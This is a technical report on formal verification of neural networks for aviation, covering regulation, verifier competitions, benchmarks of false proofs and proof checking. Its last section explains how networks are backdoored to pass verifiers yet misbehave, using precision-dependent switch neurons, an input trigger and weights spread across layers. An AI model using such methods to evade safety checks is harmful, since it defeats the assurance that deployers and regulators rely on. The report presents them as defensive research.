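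Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, formalise both this property, which they call stability, and monotonicity. For a wear estimator, the natural monotonicity requirement is that worse readings never produce a longer estimated life. Proving this rules out a dangerous kind of error even when the bearing's true remaining life is unknown. Kirov and colleagues note that in one case "monotonicity" instead describes the sequence of an indicator's values over the time window, not the relation between the indicator and the estimated life. Anyone who reports a proof of monotonicity therefore has to say which meaning they are using.

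As with a classifier's certificate, neither property shows that the answer is right.

Kirov and Rollini (2024), in *Benchmark*, released the trained networks, the test data and the procedure that generates the properties, so developers of other verification tools can repeat the checks on the same estimator. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses the benchmark, with monotonicity checks that shift the readings by 5% to 20% from a given point.

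Such a check can miss a fault between two shifted versions if it compares each one only with the original point. Suppose the estimate is 200 hours at the original readings, 150 hours with 10% more wear and 190 hours with 20% more. Both shifted estimates are below 200, so the network passes, even though its estimate rises by 40 hours as the added wear goes from 10% to 20%.

### Local proofs for a global requirement

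An airline needs the estimator to behave well on every bearing it is used on, not only those in the test data. Kirov and colleagues replace each global property with a set of local properties around the points of the test dataset. They call this set representative, but leave it to future work to show that the replacement is sound in practice and to bound the error it introduces.

This is a large gap. If every input may move by 5% of its range in either direction, one region covers a tenth of the range of each input. Filling the whole space then takes at least 100,000 regions with five inputs, and at least 10²⁰ with 20. Real bearings produce only a small part of all conceivable readings, so fewer regions should be enough in practice, but somebody still has to show that the test points cover that part.

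Kirov and colleagues check the local properties using abstract interpretation and simulations. Like interval bound propagation, abstract interpretation bounds all the outputs for a region of inputs at once. The simulations are used to search for counterexamples. Cases that neither technique settles remain unresolved.

EASA says that the demonstrations gave concrete evidence of how formal methods can help check stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but its summary doesn't give the number of cases the tools proved, refuted or left open. These counts matter because the same description would fit a network with 95% of its checks proved and one with 20%. Katz and colleagues' results for the collision avoidance networks were informative largely because they included the failures and timeouts.

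Collins's work on another network, a collision avoidance planner from Boeing, shows why refuted cases deserve as much attention as proved ones. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) reports that the verifier Marabou confirmed that, as expected, the aircraft always turns away from an intruder flying in the same direction and less than 2,750 metres away. The analysis also found that the aircraft does not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

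EASA names scaling as the main obstacle and calls for more research on networks with many inputs. The bearing benchmark contains three networks that differ in input size and number of filters, the small pattern detectors in a convolutional network. All three are simple by current standards. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes them as having only convolutional and fully connected layers with ReLU units.

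Cofer, who works at Collins, concludes that aviation should begin with networks that read a few sensor values with known minimums and maximums, and leave images for later. For networks with so few inputs, all bounded, local proofs can be combined into a global one. In a talk hosted by MathWorks, Collins presents a method that divides the whole input space into regions and tries to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold in each one. The hybrid collision avoidance design uses boxes in the same way, and neither method is practical with many inputs.

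### Five per cent of what?

Airbus researchers have applied stability checks to surrogate models, networks that imitate a slow physical simulation. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) study surrogates that predict the stress in an aircraft part. The talk *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* covers another surrogate application, estimating how far an aircraft travels before it stops.

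Ducoffe (2024), in *Robustness Verification*, sets out the stability check for a network with several outputs. Around an input X there is a region of 5%, and each output i has a lower limit lᵢ(X) and an upper limit uᵢ(X). For any other point Z in the region, the check computes

g(Z; X) = maxᵢ max(fᵢ(Z) − uᵢ(X), lᵢ(X) − fᵢ(Z)).

The function g is the largest amount by which any output exceeds its limits, and it is negative when every output is strictly within its limits. The property holds if g is at most zero everywhere in the region.

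Suppose a surrogate predicts a stress of 300 megapascals, and the limits are 285 and 315. If the prediction at a nearby point is 310, it is 5 below the upper limit and 25 above the lower one. The two differences are therefore −5 and −25, and g is the larger, −5, so the point passes. If the prediction is 318, the differences are 3 and −33, so g is 3 and the point is a counterexample. A verifier proves the property if its upper bound on g for the whole region is zero or less.

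Ducoffe's region is labelled 5%|X|, which suggests that each input may change by 5% of its own size. The allowed change then depends on the units. At 20 degrees Celsius, 5% is one degree, but the same temperature is 293 kelvin, and 5% of that is almost 15 degrees. Under this rule, an input of zero cannot change at all. A deployer who reports "stable to within 5%" should therefore give the resulting range for each input in physical units and compare it with the accuracy of the sensor or the manufacturing tolerance of the part.

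How the errors arise also matters. A badly calibrated vibration sensor might raise every reading in the estimator's time window by 3%, while electrical noise changes each reading separately. A 5% box around the readings covers both, but it also includes sequences that alternate between 5% too low and 5% too high, which no worn bearing would produce. If the only counterexample is such a sequence, an engineer may reasonably decide that it doesn't matter, but should record both the counterexample and the decision.

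One advantage of surrogates over the bearing estimator is that developers can run the original simulation on a counterexample and see whether the network is wrong or the real stress also changes sharply there. If the stress does change sharply, the tolerance was too strict. EASA recognises this advantage. It normally prefers real-world test data, but its guidance allows a surrogate's test set to come entirely from the high-fidelity model.

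### What current rules say about formal proof

A company seeking approval for a network like these can consult several documents. EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper whose second issue dates from March 2024, explains what the agency expects. An industry committee is writing a standard, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) works case by case. Outside aviation there are the EU's AI Act, the international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, and a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST.

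| Document | Standing in late 2026 | Place of formal proof | Perturbation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, Issue 2 | Published, not binding | Mentioned as promising for local checks | Should represent operating conditions |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft | Open until publication | Open until publication |
| FAA practice | Agreed for each project | Not prescribed | Developer sets a sensitivity requirement |
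| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, with staged application dates | Not mentioned | No figure |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard | The subject of the standard | Developer defines the input domain |
| NIST taxonomy, 2025 | Voluntary reference | Mentioned as one defence | No figure |

### EASA's guidance

EASA's central term is the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which a machine-learning component is supposed to work. Three of the guidance's numbered objectives directly concern robustness certificates.

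Under LM-02, the applicant should choose measures of stability and robustness, and acceptable levels for them, before training. The size of the perturbation should be representative of the operational design domain. For the bearing estimator, the applicant therefore needs to justify a 5% region based on the sensors and the aircraft, not on what the verifier can handle.

LM-12 requires the applicant to verify stability, meaning tolerance of ordinary fluctuations such as sensor noise. The verification must cover the whole operational design domain, including edge and corner cases. Certificates around test points do not meet this objective by themselves, for the reason given above.

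LM-13 concerns robustness, by which EASA means behaviour in adverse conditions such as snow or fog in front of a camera, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial cases. EASA calls formal methods a "promising" means of compliance but cautions that current ones seem limited to local evaluations. In the use it describes in most detail, which requires no proof, a solver searches for an input that makes the network fail, and the developers add that input to the training data.

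Most verification researchers call the local property "robustness", while the aviation documents call it "stability" and reserve "robustness" for harsher conditions. Cofer's definitions are slightly different again, with stability covering small changes around training points, generalisation covering new inputs between them, and robustness covering inputs near the edge of the domain. A certificate labelled "robustness" may therefore be evidence for an objective with a different name.

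EASA also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do in operation than in development. One of the formulas it gives limits the gap to

√((d·ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples, d measures the complexity of the model family, and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. With a million examples, d = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, the gap could be as large as 23 percentage points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data, and points to bounds from a large separate test set instead. Local certificates around test points don't replace this evidence.

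The guidance is not binding, and EASA describes it as neither definitive nor detailed. But companies can already use it in approval projects, and EASA is turning it into rules. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the plan for that work, is based on Issue 2. A first proposal, NPA 2025-07, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would add them to the rules for each area of aviation.

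EASA (2026) has also published a proposed third issue of the guidance, which is open for comment until 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and advanced automation that does not require a person to be present during the operation.

ForMuLA contributed to MLEAP, a larger research project on approving machine learning. EASA launched MLEAP in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the verification software company Numalis and the French testing laboratory LNE. The project tried methods and tools on three uses: transcribing air traffic control speech, avoiding collisions between drones with ACAS Xu, and inspecting parts from images. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report* recommends methods and tools for meeting the objectives, but these research recommendations don't oblige EASA to accept a particular proof.

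### The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983

EASA and the FAA both accept DO-178C, a long-established standard for ordinary aircraft software, and the industry hopes they will both accept a standard for machine learning too. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one.

ED-324 has taken longer than planned. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target date, when about 1,800 comments from a first ballot were still unresolved. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, due for publication on 31 December, with worked use cases and other supporting documents due in June 2027. Nobody can claim to comply with the standard until the final text is published.

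The 2025 draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades components by how severe the consequences of failure would be, from design assurance level (DAL) A for catastrophic ones down through B, C and D. The first issue goes no higher than level C, and Bezzecchi and colleagues say the committee has not yet agreed on A or B. EASA's initial policy has the same limit.

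The first issue also excludes information security, on which EUROCAE is preparing a separate report. A stability certificate can therefore serve as evidence under the standard about sensor noise and other accidental changes, but the standard will not specify which changes a deliberate attacker might make.

In Cofer's 2023 account, the process requires developers to show that a trained network has no unintended behaviour, through its generalisation, stability and robustness. For simple networks, Cofer lists formal methods as one way to do this, along with ordinary mathematical reasoning and extremely dense test data. If the final text of the standard follows this account, a proof will be optional, and many small networks could do without one.

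### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. Its best-documented case is another surrogate, a small neural network that Collins used to replace a slow algorithm for recommending cruising altitudes. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice. A failure would have minor consequences, so the function is at level D.

Bezzecchi and colleagues list the evidence that Collins submitted: the network's design and operating domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. The list doesn't include a formal proof. The FAA and Collins agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing requirements, and the FAA recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper. The agreement is a useful precedent for low-risk functions, but we can infer little from it about what the agency would want at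 level C or above.

The FAA worries that ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a network and not enough on the finished product. It wants requirements for six characteristics of the deployed model, including sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. A stability certificate would suit a sensitivity requirement well because it gives an upper limit on that change for the finished network over a stated region.

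Two recent FAA research reports don't change the rules. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers work from 2021 to 2024. It recommends new standards and certification processes for AI and emphasizes run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the system during operation and can switch control to a backup. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026) examines a system at the highest assurance level, well above the draft standard's limit. The FAA published the second report to exchange information and does not endorse its contents.

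### The AI Act, ISO/IEC 24029-2 and NIST

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against inputs designed to make the model fail. The article doesn't mention formal proof or set a radius. Other articles require providers to describe the tests and robustness measures in technical documentation, and to give deployers instructions that state the expected level of robustness and the circumstances that could reduce it. A certificate could support such a statement if the instructions also give its norm, radius and input domain.

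The Act as adopted in 2024 set these requirements to apply from 2 August 2026 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Anyone planning around Article 15 should check the amended text for the dates in force.

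Under Article 108 of the Act, the EU must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules, and EASA's NPA 2025-07 is the first step. An aircraft manufacturer will therefore meet Article 15 mainly through EASA's specifications.

ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) is the only document here about formal proof. It describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, starting with defining the domain of inputs over which a property should hold. A customer who wants to write "formal robustness assessment" into a contract can cite the standard for an agreed meaning of the phrase. But the standard is voluntary, and the developer still has to justify the domain for the product.

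NIST's taxonomy gives people common names for attacks and defences, and sets no requirements. It discusses randomized smoothing, formal verification and training on adversarial examples as defences against altered inputs, and warns about lost accuracy and added computation. It is most useful to a deployer as a checklist of attacks that a per-input certificate does not cover, such as poisoned training data and model theft.

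### Qualifying the verifier

In aviation, the authority must also decide whether it can trust the program that produced a proof. Under DO-178C, a developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required check and nobody verifies its output. Qualification means showing that the tool does what its users rely on it to do, and the evidence required depends on the risk. DO-333, a supplement on formal methods, also requires the developer to justify the soundness of the analysis and every assumption behind it.

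EASA applies the same principle to training software in objective LM-03. Applicants must document the credit they seek from the training environment, meaning the checks they want to skip because they trust it, and qualify the environment to match. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the preferred approach is to rely on the training environment as little as possible and examine the finished network.

How much an engineer has to trust a neural network verifier depends on its answer. If the bearing estimator's verifier reports a counterexample, an engineer can run the network on those readings and see whether the estimate moves too far. If it reports that a property holds, no single run can confirm it, so the estimator's developer has to qualify the verifier or use one that writes out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. Most research verifiers come without qualification evidence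 and change often, so a company would need to freeze one version, record its settings and produce the evidence again after every update.

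## Wrong answers from neural network verifiers

The best public record of verifier mistakes comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition that supplied several benchmarks in the earlier sections. The organisers run every tool on the same tasks, on rented machines of equal cost. Each task is a network, a property and a time limit. In July 2025, seven verifiers competed on the 16 benchmarks of the main track.

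### What a wrong answer costs

The contest gives a verifier 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, deducts 150 for a wrong answer, and gives nothing for "unknown" or a timeout. If an answer has a 95% chance of being correct, the tool still gains 2 points on average by giving it, since 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150 = 2. The penalty is reasonable for a contest, but no aircraft manufacturer could accept a verifier that is wrong in 5% of its proofs. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark also scores zero there, so further mistakes don't lower its score.

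The competition organisers don't know the right answers to most tasks. They can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to provide a valid counterexample. If it does, every tool that answered "proved" loses points. A false proof is therefore detected only if another tool finds a counterexample, and otherwise it earns the same 10 points as a correct proof.

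### Two counts for 2025

Kaulen and colleagues counted the wrong answers in the main track under two rules. The strict rule accepts a counterexample only if the network violates the property when the organisers rerun it. The other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The counts include both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Strict rule | With tolerance | Source of the additional errors |
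|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | Networks with hidden counterexamples |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | CIFAR-100 image classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | Networks with hidden counterexamples |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | Camera movement (MetaRoom) |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | – |

The organisers added the second count because some counterexamples failed when replayed on other hardware, which can round the same calculation differently. Suppose a property requires class A to score higher than class B. At some input, B leads by 0.0000002 on the verifier's machine, but A leads by 0.0000003 on the organisers' machine. This counterexample is valid only under the rule with a tolerance. Each extra counterexample the organisers accept can cause other tools' "proved" answers to be counted as errors.

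The strict count of wrong answers is too low. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test made of networks with deliberately hidden counterexamples, and the 2025 competition included a version in which all 50 tasks had a counterexample. NeuralSAT returned "proved" on 12 of these tasks and CORA on 18, and both tools earned points for these wrong answers under the strict rule.

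The safeNLP results have the same problem on a larger scale. Under the strict rule, α,β-CROWN earned points for counterexamples on 647 of the 1,080 tasks, while SobolBox earned points for answering "proved" on 795. These total 1,442, so the organisers rewarded two contradictory answers on at least 362 tasks.

The tolerance can make the count of errors too high. If A's smallest lead anywhere in the region is 0.0000005, the property holds, but the tolerance causes a verifier's correct proof to be counted as an error. PyRAT's two errors could be of this kind.

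Most of the errors come from SobolBox, which samples inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs, and reports "proved" if the range it finds contains no violation. This method doesn't prove the property, and its developer calls the results "high-confidence but unsound". Without SobolBox, there were 7 errors under the strict rule and 58 with the tolerance.

NNV's 19 errors probably have a similar cause, because for large networks it can use a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. It answered "proved" for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 tasks, which put it first on that benchmark under the strict rule. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the tasks, including 19 for which NNV had answered "proved". NNV also answered "proved" for all 71 tasks that α,β-CROWN could not settle. Given NNV's record on the 29, a deployer should not rely on those 71 answers.

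### How much the winner's clean record proves

α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, had no errors under either rule. It found counterexamples on 1,082 tasks in the main track, and no other tool showed that it had called a false property proved. If those 1,082 were a random sample of false properties, its chance of wrongly proving another one would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence.

These are only the false properties for which a tool could find a counterexample, however, so they are not a random sample. If a verifier claimed to prove a false property whose counterexamples were harder to find, the error would probably go unnoticed. For example, one benchmark of small vision transformers excludes most images for which an attack succeeded. No tool reported a counterexample on it in 2025, so any false proof would have counted as correct. Zhou and colleagues report that this happened in 2023,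 when the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every task in a vision transformer benchmark and no competitor could refute any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound.

### The 2026 results

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* lists eight tools with wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Thirteen tools entered the competition in July 2026, and the main track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 tasks. α,β-CROWN won again, this time with one error.

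| Tool | Wrong answers | Accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

Most of Agate's 955 errors are probably bad counterexamples rather than false proofs. Its developer reports a last-minute bug in the code that writes counterexamples to a file, and none of Agate's accepted answers was a claim of a violation. A deployer would have lost some time to the bug but could have caught it by rerunning the network on each counterexample.

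NeuralSAT's error count rose from 5 or 17 to 94, although the competition reports list the same version for both years. If the listing is correct, the increase comes from the new tasks and rules. A tool's error count in one competition is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on a deployer's own network.

The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. The input must now lie exactly within the stated limits, and they run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output then violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts against tools that answered "proved". If the output only comes within 10⁻⁴ of a violation, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the other tools lose nothing. This avoids penalising tools for rounding differences, but two contradictory answers can still both earn points, and a false proof can go uncounted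 if the only known counterexamples are borderline.

Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It had 3,108 accepted answers and no recorded errors. If a competitive verifier now takes two months to write, more deployers could build a second one to check the first.

### SoundnessBench

Zhou and colleagues wanted to test verifiers on properties that look true but are known to be false. They built 26 small networks that sort random inputs of 10 to 75 values into two classes. For each network, they chose ten inputs and planted a counterexample near the edge of the permitted region around each. They added ten ordinary inputs per network so that developers could not assume every property was false.

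Training a network this way is difficult because the network has to misclassify the planted point but correctly classify the other points that attacks find nearby. Zhou and colleagues trained the network to score the wrong class only slightly above the correct one at the planted point, because a larger gap would help attacks find it. They also trained each network on the attacks from up to 300 earlier rounds, since training only on the newest attack tended to undo what the network had learned from the others. In a test without the earlier attacks, none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden.

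They then attacked every region with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each, and with a second, standard set of attacks. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a planted point to the nearest correctly classified input was between 0.0003 and 0.0007, while the permitted changes were 0.5 and 0.2. An attack can easily miss such a small pocket of misclassified inputs, but a sound verifier cannot declare a region safe if it contains one.

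Three verifiers "proved" properties that were false. In one of their two main settings, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" all ten false properties on two networks with average pooling, a layer that averages the values inside a small window as it slides over an image. Marabou's 2023 version "proved" 29 false properties, 19 on vision transformers and 10 on a network that uses the tanh function. PyRAT and Marabou's 2024 version made no such errors, but neither could handle the transformers.

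The average-pooling errors came from auto_LiRPA, a library that both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use to calculate bounds. It calculated bounds as if the pooling window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds without warning when a network moved the window by a different distance. The developers fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect a fault in how their program works with Gurobi, a commercial optimisation package, but nobody has found the exact cause.

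Passing SoundnessBench is weaker evidence about a verifier than failing it. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately added bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and tested them on four of the benchmark's networks. In one experiment, the verifiers ignored a random share of the smaller problems into which they split each task. The benchmark detected this only when they ignored at least 38%, so a verifier that skipped a third of them would have passed. In another, the benchmark detected wrongly narrowed bounds only when they were at least 26% too narrow. Many real bugs would have smaller effects than these, so the benchmark could miss them.

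α,β-CROWN's perfect result on the 2025 competition version also deserves some caution. Its own developers submitted that benchmark, and the published description says that every task has a counterexample, so any team could have set its tool never to answer "proved" there. In the 2026 description, only some of the tasks contain planted counterexamples.

### Answers known from logic

SAT ReLU, another benchmark in the competition, gets its known answers from logic formulas. Its designer generated 100 formulas, half of which have a solution, with up to 100 true-or-false variables each, and turned each formula into a network. The network has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution.

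For example, the condition "a or b or not c" fails only when a and b are 0 and c is 1. A unit that computes ReLU(c − a − b) gives 1 then and 0 otherwise, so the network can count the failed conditions by adding up the outputs of such units. Other units rule out inputs between 0 and 1 by computing, for instance, x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between.

Unlike SoundnessBench, this test can detect both kinds of error. In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 100 tasks correctly, while SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers. But the test's networks have a single hidden layer and no pooling, so it could not have exposed the average-pooling bug.

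The competition does not yet score verifiers against known answers, and both years' reports only list this as an idea to explore. If the organisers had done so in 2025, the strict rule could not have rewarded the 30 false proofs by NeuralSAT and CORA on the tasks with hidden counterexamples.

### Ways to check a proof

A deployer who relies on a particular proof needs more than a good test record for the verifier. The table compares four ways to reduce the risk of a false proof.

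| Method | Extra computation | Size limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second verifier | At least one more full run per property | Whatever both tools can handle | Errors in shared code |
| Tests with known answers | One set of runs per software version | 75 inputs in the original SoundnessBench, 100 in SAT ReLU | Errors that the test networks do not trigger |
| A proof that another program checks | Writing and checking every case of the proof | Number of cases | Errors in translating the network |
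| A formally verified certifier | One calculation per network, then a comparison per input | Networks with a small Lipschitz constant | Errors outside the verified code |

Cross-checking works on the largest networks. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 tasks for the competition's ImageNet network with 138 million parameters, and nnenum settled 15 of them. The two tools must not share code, though. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT took the first two places that year, but the older versions that Zhou and colleagues tested agreed on the same false proofs because both used auto_LiRPA. The second tool must also finish in time. PyRAT avoided the average-pooling errors but settled none of the average-pooling tasks.

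Verifiers can also give different answers because they interpret the property differently. Until 2026, the competition's file format had no precise grammar, and each team wrote its own parser. The new version has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers in several programming languages.

ACT, one of the 2026 entrants, includes a check that takes less computation, needing only a few ordinary runs of the network. It compares the network's internal values on sample inputs with the bounds that the verifier calculated. A value outside its bounds proves that the verifier has a bug. This check might well have exposed the average-pooling error, but it cannot show that the bounds are right for inputs outside the sample.

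### Proofs that another program can check

The small network in the first section shows how a simple program can check a verifier's proof. The network has two hidden units, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2), and answers A when h1 + h2 is greater than 0.5. Suppose a verifier reports that the answer stays A around the point (0.6, 0.2) for changes of up to 0.3. The smallest possible x1 is then 0.3. If a counterexample existed, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

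- h1 ≥ x1 − x2
- h2 ≥ x1 + x2
- x1 ≥ 0.3
- h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5

The proof consists of the multipliers 1, 1, 2 and 1. Adding the first two conditions gives h1 + h2 ≥ 2x1, and twice the third gives 2x1 ≥ 0.6. Together with the fourth, these imply 0.6 ≤ 0.5, which is impossible, so there is no counterexample. The checker only has to multiply and add, and it doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers.

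Verifying larger networks usually requires branch and bound, and the proof then needs a separate list of multipliers for every case. The checker must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region. A proof with a million cases, 1,000 multipliers per case and eight bytes per multiplier takes up 8 GB. Proof checking suits collision avoidance networks better than large image classifiers, where the number of cases can grow much faster.

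The checker must also read the original network file. If it relied on the verifier's description of the network, and that description got an average-pooling layer wrong, it could confirm a correct proof about the wrong network.

In 2022, Isac and colleagues described a version of the Marabou verifier that produces proofs. Zhou and colleagues point out that each of these methods is tied to one verifier and cannot test others. The organisers of VNN-COMP call mandatory proofs a long-term goal, so a competition result does not yet show that a tool can produce a proof. If the network is small enough, a checked proof is better evidence than agreement between two tools, and it would also reduce the amount of software a manufacturer has to qualify.

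### A certifier with a proof of its own code

Another option is to prove that the certifying program itself is correct. At the verification conference CAV 2025, Tobler, Syeda and Murray presented such a program for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They also showed that earlier, unverified programs for the same task could issue false certificates.

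One cause is power iteration, a common way to estimate the most a layer can stretch a change to its input. The method measures the stretch in one direction, then moves towards directions with more. If a layer doubles its first input and leaves the second unchanged, its greatest stretch is 2. Starting from a direction halfway between the two inputs, the method first gives 1.58 and then 1.96. It approaches 2 from below, so stopping early always gives an estimate that is too low. With a margin of 0.7, the first estimate would certify a radius of 0.44, although only 0.35 is justified.

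A safe program needs an upper bound instead. A simple one is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which here is √5, or about 2.24. This gives a smaller but valid radius of 0.31.

Like other certifiers based on the Lipschitz constant, this one is fast enough for live inputs. But it works only for networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, and it can't replace a general verifier for properties such as those of the collision avoidance networks. The proof covers only the certifier's code, so the deployer still has to make sure that the certifier receives the right weights and that rounding in the running network can't invalidate the result.

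## Networks that pass verification and fail when run

Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers round most results to a fixed number of digits, so the deployed network is a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Even the formally verified certifier described at the end of the previous section has this gap, because its proof assumes that the network itself never rounds.

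Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits of each number, and double precision keeps 53. The two formats give different results for 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1. The first step, 2²⁴ + 1, gives 16,777,217, which needs 25 binary digits. Single precision rounds this to 16,777,216, so subtracting 2²⁴ leaves 0. Double precision keeps every digit and gives 1.

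The order of the additions matters too. If a program subtracts first, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 even in single precision. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers two at a time. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many units that work in parallel, and the order in which it combines their results depends on the hardware, the software library and sometimes the timing of the run.

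### A neuron that detects its environment

In a 2025 ICML paper, researchers used this effect to build networks that pass verification but misbehave on certain machines. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the output that the network would give in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce, given the precision and order of operations on the machine that runs it.

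The output of a unit that computes ReLU(2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴) depends only on the computing environment. It is 1 in double precision and 0 in single precision, so an attacker can use the unit as a switch.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, had already shown how to connect a switch to a working classifier. Their network keeps two copies of its scores for the ten digits. One copy is correct, and the other is shifted by one place, so it would label a picture of a 3 as a 4. The switch subtracts 2,000 from every score in one copy, and the ReLU units that follow turn those scores into zeros, so the other copy determines the label.

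The ICML researchers tested their backdoors on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Changing the precision reduced one network's accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. Random guessing would get about 10% right, so this backdoor was replacing correct labels with wrong ones. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed it, as well as the hardest of the backdoors that react to the order of operations.

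An ordinary test on the production machine would expose this particular network, though, because its accuracy on the test digits there is 0.11%. The danger is greater if the product also runs on machines that nobody tests, such as many models of phone, or if the backdoor also requires a trigger in the input.

### Why interval arithmetic can miss the real output

A careful implementation of interval arithmetic rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The interval always contains the exact result, so the method is sound in theory, but it can exclude the value the deployed network computes. If the verifier subtracts first in the example above, no step needs rounding and the interval contains only 1, but a network that adds the 1 first in single precision outputs 0. A verifier that works in double precision also excludes this 0, even if it uses the network's order.

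The bounds do hold if the verifier performs the same operations as the network, in the same order and at the same precision. After the first addition, the verifier's interval runs from 16,777,216 (2²⁴) to 16,777,218, the single-precision numbers on either side of the exact value. Subtracting 2²⁴ gives an interval from 0 to 2, which contains both the exact result and the deployed one. This works in general because rounding to nearest never goes past the closest representable number above or below the exact value.

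A deployer who relies on such bounds also has to fix the order in which the product adds numbers. *TAO* (2025) describes software libraries that make results reproducible but noticeably reduce speed and add engineering work. It also describes a tool, FPRev, that works out the order a given system uses.

If the order of addition changes from run to run, the verifier has to allow for every possible order, but it doesn't need to try each one. For a sum of n numbers in single precision, the total rounding error is at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values, whatever the order. In the example this is about 4, so the result must lie between −3 and 5. This bound is very loose only because two huge numbers cancel. For three numbers of ordinary size, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the error is at most 0.0000002.

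### Earlier attacks on verifiers and certificates

The 2021 attack by Zombori and colleagues exploited a rounding error in the verifier, while the network itself computed its switch correctly. The attack targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to a general optimisation program. The switch added 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1, and the optimisation program lost the 1 to rounding, so MIPVerify treated the switch as permanently off.

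The trigger was a slightly brighter pixel in the top left corner, which is always black in MNIST pictures. This change was well within the radius that MIPVerify was checking, so every test picture had a counterexample. MIPVerify reported a failure for only 4.38% of them, the same share as for the network without the backdoor.

A weight of 10¹⁷ would make an inspector suspicious, but an attacker can hide a large weight by spreading it over many layers. Zombori and colleagues spread a weight of 2⁵⁴ over 20 layers, with a typical weight of only about 6.5 in each, and the network still fooled MIPVerify more than 90% of the time.

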